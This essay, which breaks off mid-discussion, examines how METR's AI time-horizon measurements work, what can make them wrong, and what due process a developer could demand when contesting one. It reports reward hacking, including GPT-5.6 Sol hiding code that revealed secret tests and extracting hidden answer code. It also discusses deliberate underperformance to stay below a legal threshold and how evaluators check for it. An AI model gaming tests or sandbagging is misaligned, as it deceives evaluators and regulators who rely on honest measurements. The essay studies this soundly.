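# Secret test tasks and an AI developer's right to contest a binding horizon measurement

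## How a horizon is measured and why the tasks are kept secret

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands and edit files on a computer, read the results and try again, often for hours. To find out how much work an agent can do unsupervised, researchers give it tasks that skilled people have also done and record which ones it finishes. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, summarizes these records in a single number called the time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart of horizons with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown of AI development.

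METR keeps most of its tasks secret because a high score means little if the model has practised on them. While the measurement only informs public debate, a developer that dislikes its result can object and still release its product. But a government could attach legal consequences to the measurement. A company that had to hold back a product as a result would want to see the tasks, and showing them to the company may make them unreliable for later measurements.

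### From tasks to a number

A task consists of instructions, a working environment with whatever code or data the job needs, and a scoring rule that a computer can apply. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of very different lengths. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, when the rules must be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a trading simulator run thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes 8 hours. By January 2026 METR had a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,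 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

To measure the human time of a task, METR pays professionals to attempt it and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. Where it has no usable attempts, an expert or a researcher estimates the time. The paid professionals know their field but have never seen the project before, much like a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

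The agent then attempts the same tasks through a harness (METR calls it a "scaffold"), the software that gives the model its tools, memory and budget. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose and adjust the harness on a small separate set of development tasks. They then launch six independent runs on every task in the main suite, roughly a thousand runs in all, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring rule instead of doing the work, and rescore those runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks. The measured horizon therefore depends on both the model and the harness. When METR ran one set of tasks on two test systems, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other, and its average scores differed by more than chance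 would explain.

Every run ends as a pass or a fail. Some tasks yield a graded score, and for those METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. For the eight-hour research problems in the suite, Kwa and colleagues used the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. The next step is to fit a curve that links the chance of success to the human time:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

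Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task and t is the time the task takes a human. The analyst estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). An agent with a 10-hour horizon would then complete 91% of 1-hour tasks, 80% of 2.5-hour tasks, 50% of 10-hour tasks and 25% of 30-hour tasks.

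A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The suite contains families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and METR weights each task in proportion to one over the square root of its family's size, so tasks in larger families count less. METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap, in which the computer redraws families, tasks and runs at random from the original data, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Faulty tasks, doubtful human times and the choice of curve can add to the error.

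A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate also makes the horizon much shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

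The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, and this matters more for a law than anything in the formula. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, D. If p(t) is the agent's average success on tasks from D that take a person time t, the horizon is the value of t at which p(t) falls to one half. The same agent has a different horizon under a different D. Two reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest how large the difference can be. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents working alone on the company's own research tasks succeeded at 46% of those that need two to four hours of human work and 35% of those that need four to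 eight. METR and OpenAI estimated human effort in different ways and may have used different agents, so the choice of tasks may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is wide enough that a legal limit of one working day could fall between the two results.

### A legal line at eight hours

A law that attached duties to h would require a developer whose model reaches a certain horizon to notify an authority, admit inspectors, or hold back a release until its safeguards have passed review. To be workable, the law would have to specify the success rate, the task suite, the harness, the source of the human times, and whether the best estimate or the lower end of the interval counts.

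No law in force appears to make a horizon measurement binding. The nearest things are promises and proposals. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs. In its comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR asked for formal standards on how and when developers should measure "long-horizon autonomy". It also asked the government to prepare for possible reporting duties, but it tied those to the scale of a training run or deployment. The think tank interface points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which uses levels of autonomy to allocate liability between the person in the car and others. The parallel is only rough, because a horizon is a statistical estimate with a margin of error, while a level of driving autonomy is a category.

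Suppose a statute sets the threshold for a duty at 8 hours. The regulator tests a developer's new model on secret tasks and measures a horizon of 10 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 20. That width is realistic, since METR described its own intervals in a March 2026 analysis as often a factor of 2 in both directions. The best estimate is above the threshold, but a good part of the interval is below it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with a true horizon of exactly 8 hours would be measured at 10 hours or more in about one test out of four. A more cautious statute might require the whole interval to be above the threshold, but with errors of this size, the duty would not apply to any model until its measured horizon reached about 16 hours.

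### What exposure does to the result

Exposure occurs when a task or its solution reaches the developer or its training data before the test. The simplest harm is that the model memorises a solution. If the training data included a worked answer to an eight-hour task, the model may reproduce it in minutes. The fitting procedure will then count a success at eight hours, even though the model did none of the planning and debugging that the eight hours represent. Because long tasks are scarce, a few such successes can raise h substantially.

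A developer can also train a model for a type of task without having seen the test answers. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose solutions a computer can check, as Newsroom America explains. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so they closely resemble these practice problems. A company that knows the suite includes tasks such as speeding up a slow program can generate a thousand tasks of that type and train on them. The model does get better at those tasks, so its score on them is accurate. But the regulator uses the tasks as a sample of a much larger body of work, and after this training the score overstates how well the model can do that work.

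Selection is harder to spot, because no single model needs special preparation. A developer usually has several private variants of a model and can choose which to submit. In the invented case, it would want to submit one that scores low. Suppose five variants each have a true horizon of 10 hours, and each test errs independently within a range of 5 to 20 hours. The lowest of the five results would typically be near 6.6 hours, and there is an almost 80% chance that at least one would fall below the 8-hour line. The real effect would be smaller, because variants tested on the same tasks share much of the error. But the developer can select this way only if it can score its variants in private, which takes either a copy of the tasks or an unlimited number of official attempts. A regulator therefore has to keep the tasks from the developer and limit its official attempts.

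Developers want high scores for marketing, as most discussion of leaked benchmarks assumes, but a legal threshold that imposes burdens on models above it gives them a reason to want low ones. Leaked tasks can then distort the measurement in both directions. Accidental memorisation can lift an innocent developer's model over the threshold, imposing a duty that the model's real ability would not have triggered. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold could train its model to fail the known tasks while leaving its other abilities intact. METR already checks for underperformance of this general kind. In its evaluation of GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also based some of its confidence on OpenAI's answers to a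 checklist of assurances, which are weaker evidence when the company stands to gain from a low result.

### Secret from the public and secret from the firm

METR explains in a footnote to the earlier version of its paper, Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that it withholds tasks to make it less likely that AI systems train on them, "accidentally or intentionally". Protecting against accidental training requires different measures from protecting against intentional training.

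Developers collect so much training text from the internet that a task posted on a website can end up in every company's next model by accident. Keeping tasks secret from the public prevents most of these accidents. It gives less protection against the developer being tested, which has the strongest motive to use the tasks and can get them from the test itself. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the instructions there, followed by the contents of every file the agent opens. For openly available models, METR looks for a hosting company that retains no data, and it requires this for its private tasks. The developer of a closed model may also be its host. Secrecy then depends on the developer's promise to delete what it received, unless the regulator can run the model on machines it controls.

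The distinction also helps the developer. If an outside expert reads the tasks on the developer's behalf in a locked room, nothing goes on the internet, and the remaining risk is that the expert might pass something on. A developer that wants to contest its result can therefore ask for this much more limited access instead of publication. Tasks that the regulator will never use again need neither kind of secrecy.

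### How much the public tasks distort real results

Some of the tasks in METR's suite are public, which allows a partial check on whether exposure inflates the results. In its March 2026 analysis, METR counted 34 of the 228 tasks, about 15%, whose instructions and solutions were both openly available, with a request not to train on them. It then recalculated each model's horizon from the private tasks alone, which should have lowered the horizons if exposure had been inflating them.

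For most models, the new figures were within 5 to 10% of the old ones, some higher and some lower. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Under the invented statute, a regulator would have placed this model above the line using the full suite and below it using only private tasks.

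Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that should each take an expert about eight hours. All five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them, from 25% to 100% on another, from 25% to 86% on a third, and from 50% to 100% on a fourth. These jumps look suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR adds that these tasks reward optimisation (making a program faster or a model more accurate), and that Opus 4.6 does unusually well on such work in general. It suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

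This is the more likely reading, though the comparison cannot prove it. Taking out the public tasks removed whatever exposure there was, but it also removed all the RE-Bench problems, which the model is especially good at. Separating the two effects would require comparing public tasks with private ones of the same type and length, and the suite has no private RE-Bench tasks. The reassuring results for the other models also deserve some caution. Opus 4.5 already passed 28 of the 34 public tasks on every attempt, and a model could get a perfect score on a public task either because it is capable or because it remembers the answer.

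Other evidence about contamination is indirect. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of METR's internal code repairs, which no model could have seen. The agents did about as well as their horizons predicted when the length of each repair was based on how long contractors took. If the main suite were heavily contaminated, the agents should have done worse than predicted. The same researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of repairs to well-known open-source programs. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The difference could arise if newer models had read more of the repairs during training. It could also arise, as Kwa and colleagues suggest, if the benchmark's time labels understate how long the easier repairs take an outsider. Their figures do not show which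 explanation is correct.

So the published results contain no clear case of exposure inflating a horizon. But they come from a period when no legal duty depended on the result. In the Opus 4.6 episode, five tasks, about 2% of the suite, accounted for most of a difference of nearly five hours, so a developer would need to influence only a few tasks to change a horizon substantially.

Hiding the task instructions may do little to stop a developer determined to influence the results. METR's papers print short descriptions of sample tasks with their human times, and one line about speeding up a trading simulator is enough for a contractor to write dozens of similar exercises. A regulator could fairly say that a model trained on these can really do that type of work, and that the law should treat it accordingly. But a high score after such training would not show that the agent can manage ten-hour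 tasks of many kinds, which is what a ten-hour horizon is taken to mean and presumably why the statute would attach duties to it. To keep the measurement valid for many kinds of work, the regulator would have to conceal the tasks' topics or keep changing them, and either step would leave the developer with less to examine when it doubts the result.

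## What can be wrong with a result and what a developer must see to prove it

In the invented case, the regulator measures a horizon of 10 hours and the duty begins at 8. To escape the duty, the developer has to find an error whose correction lowers the result by more than 20%. Errors of that size are common in this kind of measurement. An analyst can prove some of them from a spreadsheet of results alone, but can find others only by reading the instructions, the scoring rule and the agent's attempt together.

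### Defective tasks and scoring rules

The best evidence on defective tasks comes from audits by people who could read everything. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports one such audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software repair problems. In 2024, three experts had independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI had kept 500. For the new audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. Another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The rate for the whole collection is probably lower, since OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, but the roughly 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the 500.

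The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that requires a detail the instructions never mention. For example, the tests for a repair to pylint, a program that checks Python code, require a function named "get_annotation". The instructions don't give that name, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for work that nobody asked for. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes only one bug, but its tests cover three.

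OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection with longer tasks, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken (27.4% of the collection). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers' view of what was wrong overlapped with the agents' in only 74% of cases, so even reviewers with full access will disagree about some tasks.

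Both collections consist of repairs that programmers made for their own purposes, but tasks written specially for a test can also contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed before human reviewers had finished their work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%, and Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Few outsiders had access to the problems, so few could have found these errors.

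METR's suite has needed repairs on a similar scale. When METR revised it in January 2026, it removed 15 of the 170 old tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the suite in total. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a scoring error, or a task that an agent could easily cheat on. METR found these problems itself, and a regulator that maintained its tasks as carefully would presumably find some too. But it would find them on its own schedule, perhaps after the duty had taken effect.

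Correcting most of these defects would not help a developer that wants a lower horizon. A test that rejects correct work makes the model look weaker than it is, so correcting the test raises the horizon. The FrontierMath corrections raised scores for all models and left their ranking mostly unchanged, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The developer would be helped by correcting a test that checks too little and lets unfinished work pass. Such tests are rarer. In SWE-bench Pro, the agents found them in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers found them in 9.4%.

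A rough calculation shows how far defects of this kind could move a horizon. Suppose that a share e of the tasks, spread evenly over all lengths, passes every attempt, good or bad. An agent with a true success rate of p then appears to succeed at a rate of p + e(1 − p). If β is 1, this apparent rate falls to one half not at h but at

t = h / (1 − 2e)

If e is 10%, a model with a true horizon of 8 hours would be measured at 10. With the engineers' figure of 9.4%, a measured 10 hours would mean a true horizon of 8.1 hours, and with the agents' 4.1%, 9.2 hours. These are upper limits on the inflation, since a lax test still catches some bad work. This defect alone would therefore probably not free the developer in the invented case, though it could if the faulty tasks were mostly long ones.

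To prove that a test task is flawed, the developer needs to see the task's text. Nobody can show that a test checks too little, for example, without reading both the test and the instructions it is supposed to enforce. OpenAI's engineers first judged each SWE-bench Pro task from its instructions, tests and a reference solution before looking at other material.

A developer that suspects accidental memorisation lifted its model's result over the threshold would also need to see the task's instructions, tests and original repair. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instructions did not explicitly call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the program's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic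 and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the instructions for some problems. GPT-5 could recognise these as memories because it had all three documents.

### Wrong human times

A sound task can still distort the horizon if its human time is wrong. In its March 2026 analysis, METR used tasks with several successful human attempts to measure how much people's completion times differ. About 80% of single attempts came within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, which METR had to approximate with the average of the attempts. Averaging four attempts per task reduces that factor to about 1.7. Where METR had both an estimate and real attempts, 80% of the estimates came within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 8 hours might therefore take 2 hours or 32 hours.

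Most of the long tasks, which matter most in measuring a strong model, have estimated rather than measured human times. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only 5. The older suite had 14 such tasks, 6 of them with measured times. The shortage is partly due to cost. Replying to a critic in 2025, Thomas Kwa wrote that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people and that he wished it had measured times for every task.

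The critic was a pseudonymous contributor to HCAST, which supplies 157 of METR's 228 tasks. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) points out that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's own task and 10 hours for the hard version. None of METR's paid testers had completed the task. The estimate rested mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had to recruit, and both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor vouches for the honesty of both but remains uneasy about the incentive.

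Measured times may err in the other direction. Testers could give up on tasks that were going badly, and mostly stopped at eight hours. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that takes some people 5 hours and others 50 will look short, abstractapplic argues. The two biases do not simply cancel, because most long tasks have estimated times and most short tasks have measured ones.

When the contributor recomputed METR's trend using only the tasks with measured times, it hardly changed. This is good evidence for the trend up to early 2025, but weaker evidence about a model near an eight-hour line. The best models then had horizons of under an hour and failed nearly all the long tasks, so whether a failed task took 10 hours or 18 had little effect on their measured horizons. When a model passes some of these tasks and fails others, that difference has its full effect on the measurement.

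METR suspects that errors in the human times inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added artificial noise to the human times, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. For the most capable models, METR roughly estimates a reduction of 30%, but it could not rule out anything between 0 and 60%. A cruder check, which capped task times at eight hours, reduced recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

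If every human time is too long by the same factor c, the measured horizon is also too long by a factor of c. The fitted curve depends only on log h − log t, so adding log c to every log t adds log c to the fitted log h and leaves the predicted success rates unchanged. In the invented case, a developer that proved the times needed a 30% cut would reduce its horizon from 10 hours to 7, below the line, and the interval from 5–20 hours to 3.5–14. The effect of errors that vary from task to task is harder to calculate, which is why METR had to simulate them. Correcting a single task, even one as odd as the 18-hour easy version, would usually move the horizon much less.

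The developer could argue much of this from records. It would need a log of every human attempt, with the time taken, the outcome and the terms of payment, and a note of who made each estimate and on what basis. If the log also identified easy and hard versions of the same task, an analyst could spot a case like the contributor's without knowing what the task was about. But if the regulator says a task takes 10 hours and the developer says 6, somebody has to attempt the task, or at least read it, to settle the disagreement.

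### The choice of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of 2 in either direction. In its January 2026 revision, METR kept 155 of the old tasks, some in altered form, and added 73. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and partly to random noise in the runs. If the revision had raised the invented model's horizon by the same percentage as GPT-5's, its 10 hours on the new suite would have been about 6.5 on the old one.

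METR thinks its new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". This is a minor flaw in a research chart, but once a duty depends on the measured horizon, the developer can fairly ask what body of work the tasks are meant to represent and whether anyone wrote that down before choosing them.

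A developer can also question whether the suite tests the right kind of work. The horizon suite consists mostly of software tasks. For its November 2026 update, METR also tried out tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that the models designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, says in its title that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A developer could argue from results like these that a horizon on software tasks overstates how long its model can work unsupervised in general. The strength of that objection depends on the statute. If the legislature was worried about long autonomous software projects, a suite of software tasks is the right one, and the model's weakness in philosophy is irrelevant.

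To contest the choice of tasks, a developer needs the regulator's selection rule, a list of the tasks' topics and lengths, and the model's result on each task. A statistician could then leave out a topic or give it less weight and recompute the horizon, much as METR did when it removed the public tasks. The developer needs the text of the tasks only if it suspects that a topic label is wrong. Sharing even the list carries a risk, because a developer that knows the topics can train for them.

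### The fitted curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that anyone with the data and code could have found. The program applied a small penalty to steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models, but it raised those of strong models, which had few tasks beyond their horizons to constrain the far end of the curve. METR found that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would bring the invented model's horizon down to exactly 8 hours.

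The choice of curve can change a horizon even when nobody has made a mistake. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Models do occasionally fail such tasks, and the program can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A strictly better performance produced a lower horizon, which would be hard to defend before a judge. Other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%, which would take the invented model from 10 hours to 6.5.

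METR also compared the different curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, refitting each curve and checking how well it predicted results for the missing family. A version that gives all models the same steepness predicted better than all the others, including the formula METR uses. A developer could therefore cite predictive accuracy as a reason to use a different curve.

A developer could not simply add the reduction from using a different curve to the reduction from correcting for noisy human times. When METR combined the two, the correction took 36 to 39% off Opus 4.6's horizon under three of the curves, but only 6% under the version with a common steepness, which had started lower. The four results were between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, all below the invented eight-hour line, while the model's official horizon was almost 12 hours. METR warns against relying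 on these figures because nobody knows the real amount of noise, but they do suggest that a developer with a result well above the line could have a serious statistical case.

The developer can show all of this without seeing the tasks. It needs one row per run, with code numbers for the task and its family, the human time, and a pass or fail, together with the program that calculates a horizon from these rows. METR publishes its analysis code and data, and the HCAST contributor reproduced its main results from them. A statute could shorten such disputes by prescribing the curve in advance. A developer could then still challenge the arithmetic, but to contest the choice of curve it would have to challenge the statute itself.

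### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of how much a harness can matter. It is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the same secret games with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, its best score was 99.9%. At low reasoning effort the gap was wider, 17.5% against 98.0%.

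These are percentages on puzzle games and do not convert into hours. METR's horizons appear to be less sensitive. When METR ran its revised suite on both its old and its new test system, o3's horizon was 116 minutes on one and 119 on the other, and the horizons of the two other models it tried also hardly changed. But METR built the old system, and the new one is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Neither came from the developer of the model under test, so a regulator cannot infer from this comparison how much a harness that a developer had tuned to its model would change the horizon.

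According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. In the invented case, the developer might complain that the regulator's harness is better than any the developer sells. The regulator could reply that customers will build a better harness within months. They would be disagreeing about what the statute is meant to measure, and they can argue about that without disclosing any of the tasks.

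A developer can also demonstrate the effect on public tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its staff looked into a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. They changed both settings and reran the public games, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was arguing for a higher score, but the method would work equally well for a developer that wanted a lower one. A developer can use public tasks to show that a harness effect exists, but its size on the secret tasks remains unknown until the regulator reruns them.

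### The treatment of cheating

The treatment of cheating has changed a published horizon more than any other choice. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same basic harness. METR counts behaviour as cheating if it improves the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

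METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave a horizon of more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then had no data, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

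All three are above an eight-hour line. But if the statute required the whole interval to be above it, the model's status would depend on how the regulator treats cheating. The model would escape the duty if cheating runs count as failures, because the interval then starts at 5 hours, and would fall under it if the regulator discards those runs, because the interval then starts at 13. The argument for counting them as failures is that the agent did not do the work. But a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly, so a failure can understate what it can do. Counting cheating as failure also creates an awkward incentive, because a developer close to the line would benefit from a model that cheats clumsily and gets caught.

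The developer itself would more likely complain that the reviewers missed some cheating and counted those runs as successes. According to its account of the method, METR flags suspicious runs by machine and by hand, and several people then review the flagged ones. To check their work, the developer must read what the agent did, command by command, and compare it with what the instructions allowed. The transcript contains the instructions and the contents of the files the agent opened, so anyone who reads it has in effect seen the task. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and instructions influences how often a model cheats, and a developer could not examine that without seeing the wording.

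### What each challenge requires

The table assumes the developer can run its own model on public tasks. Several errors appear twice because disputing the general rule usually requires much less material than disputing a particular task.

| Ground of challenge | Least material needed to prove it | Must someone see the task text? |
|---|---|---|
| A scoring rule passes unfinished work or rejects correct work | Instructions, scoring rule, reference solution, some of the agent's attempts | Yes |
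| The model had memorised a task | Instructions, scoring rule and solution, to compare with what the model can recite | Yes |
| The regulator recorded or averaged human times wrongly | Log of all human attempts, including failed and abandoned ones; basis of each estimate | No |
| The human time of a particular task is wrong | The task itself, for new people to attempt or an expert to assess | Yes |
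| The tasks do not represent the work the law is concerned with | Selection rule, topics and lengths, results for each task | No, unless the topic labels are in doubt |
| The calculation contains a mistake, or another curve fits better | Human time and pass or fail for every run, task families, analysis code | No |
| The harness was unsuitable | Harness code, settings and budget; a comparison on public tasks | No, but the size of the effect requires a rerun on the secret tasks |
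| The general rule for cheating is wrong | The horizon and its interval under each possible rule | No |
| Reviewers misjudged particular runs | Full transcripts, instructions and scoring rule for those runs | Yes |

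## What the law requires before a test result can bind a company

A developer can prove some errors only by reading the tasks, which the regulator wants to keep secret. The constitutional guarantee of due process in the United States and the rights of defence in the European Union limit the regulator's power to withhold them. No horizon law is in force, so the best guides are disputes over other government testing and vetting, such as that for seat belts, car engines, security clearances and admission to the bar.

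### When a company has something to lose

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states in the same way. Companies have this right too, but only when they stand to lose something the law protects. A regulator that only published a horizon of 10 hours, as METR does with its own results, would probably owe the developer no hearing, even if the developer lost customers as a result.

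A binding measurement is different because a duty follows from it. In *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), the government argued that a car recall was not a penalty and so raised no question of due process. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, disagreed. It held that a recall costs a manufacturer a great deal of money and so deprives it of property, just as a fine does. By the same reasoning, an order to hold back a finished model would deprive its developer of property. A duty to notify an authority would cost much less, and a court might find it enough to send the developer a letter with the result and give it a chance to reply.

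The regulator could argue that nobody has a right to release a model. Whether that argument works depends largely on the statute. If the statute lets developers release any model with a horizon below 8 hours, a developer whose model is truly below 8 has a right to release it, and a measurement that wrongly puts the model at 8 or above takes that right away. If the statute leaves every release to the regulator's discretion, the developer's claim is weaker but could still succeed. In *Willner v. Committee on Character* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on an older case about a tax board whose rules let it reject accountants "in its discretion". In that older case, the Court had still required the board to give notice and a hearing before rejecting a qualified accountant as unfit.

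Due process entitles the developer to a hearing about its own model, but not about rules that apply to every developer, such as the choice of 8 hours or a 50% success rate. A company that objects to those choices has to lobby the legislature or challenge the rule itself.

### Weighing the three factors

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set out a balancing test for how much process the government owes. George Eldridge argued that the government should have held a hearing before stopping his Social Security disability payments. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure (and the probable value of extra safeguards), and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It decided that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough.

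In the invented case, the private interest is large if the developer has to hold back its product, and the lost money is hard to recover. Under the procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a claimant who won the later hearing received all the missed payments. A developer that wins after five months gets no such repayment, and its model may be out of date by then, since horizons on METR's tasks have doubled in less than five months. However, a court may have less sympathy for a large company's lost sales than for a disabled worker's lost income.

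The risk of error is substantial. If the regulator knows nothing else about the model, a measured horizon of 10 hours with an interval of 5 to 20 leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the true horizon is below 8 hours. But this factor concerns wrongful deprivation, so only errors that raise the measured horizon count in the developer's favour. An analyst can look for most of these errors, such as overestimated human times or an unsuitable curve, in the regulator's records.

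In Eldridge's case, the Court trusted the existing procedure partly because the decisions rested on standard reports by medical specialists. A regulator could describe a horizon measurement as equally standard, but the developer would see only what the regulator chose to release, whereas Eldridge's representative could read all the information the agency relied on.

The government has an interest in keeping the test usable, because showing the tasks to one developer may weaken its measurements of every later model. It also has an interest in a quick decision if the statute is meant to prevent serious harm. But it gains nothing from wrongly restricting a model that is below the statute's threshold, since that protects nobody from the danger the legislature had in mind.

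These considerations fit into a rough inequality. Let L be the developer's loss from a wrongful restriction, Δr the amount by which a safeguard reduces the chance of one, and C the safeguard's cost to the government. The safeguard is worth having if

L × Δr > C

Suppose that L, the loss from a wrongful restriction, is $100 million, and that giving the developer the run-by-run results would reduce the chance of one from 26% to 20%. That reduction is worth $6 million, and the regulator only has to send a spreadsheet. If reading the tasks would reduce the chance by another two percentage points, that would be worth $2 million, but the regulator could plausibly argue that replacing the tasks would cost more. Although courts do not calculate like this and nobody knows the real values, the developer's claim to the run-by-run results is clearly much stronger than its claim to the full text of every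 task.

### Evidence the company has not seen

A hearing is of little use to someone who does not know the evidence. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his security clearance because of reports from confidential informants. He lost his $18,000-a-year job as a result, and the best one he could then find paid $4,400. At his hearing, a Defense Department board questioned him at length and also questioned his witnesses, but it never let him see the reports or question the people behind them.

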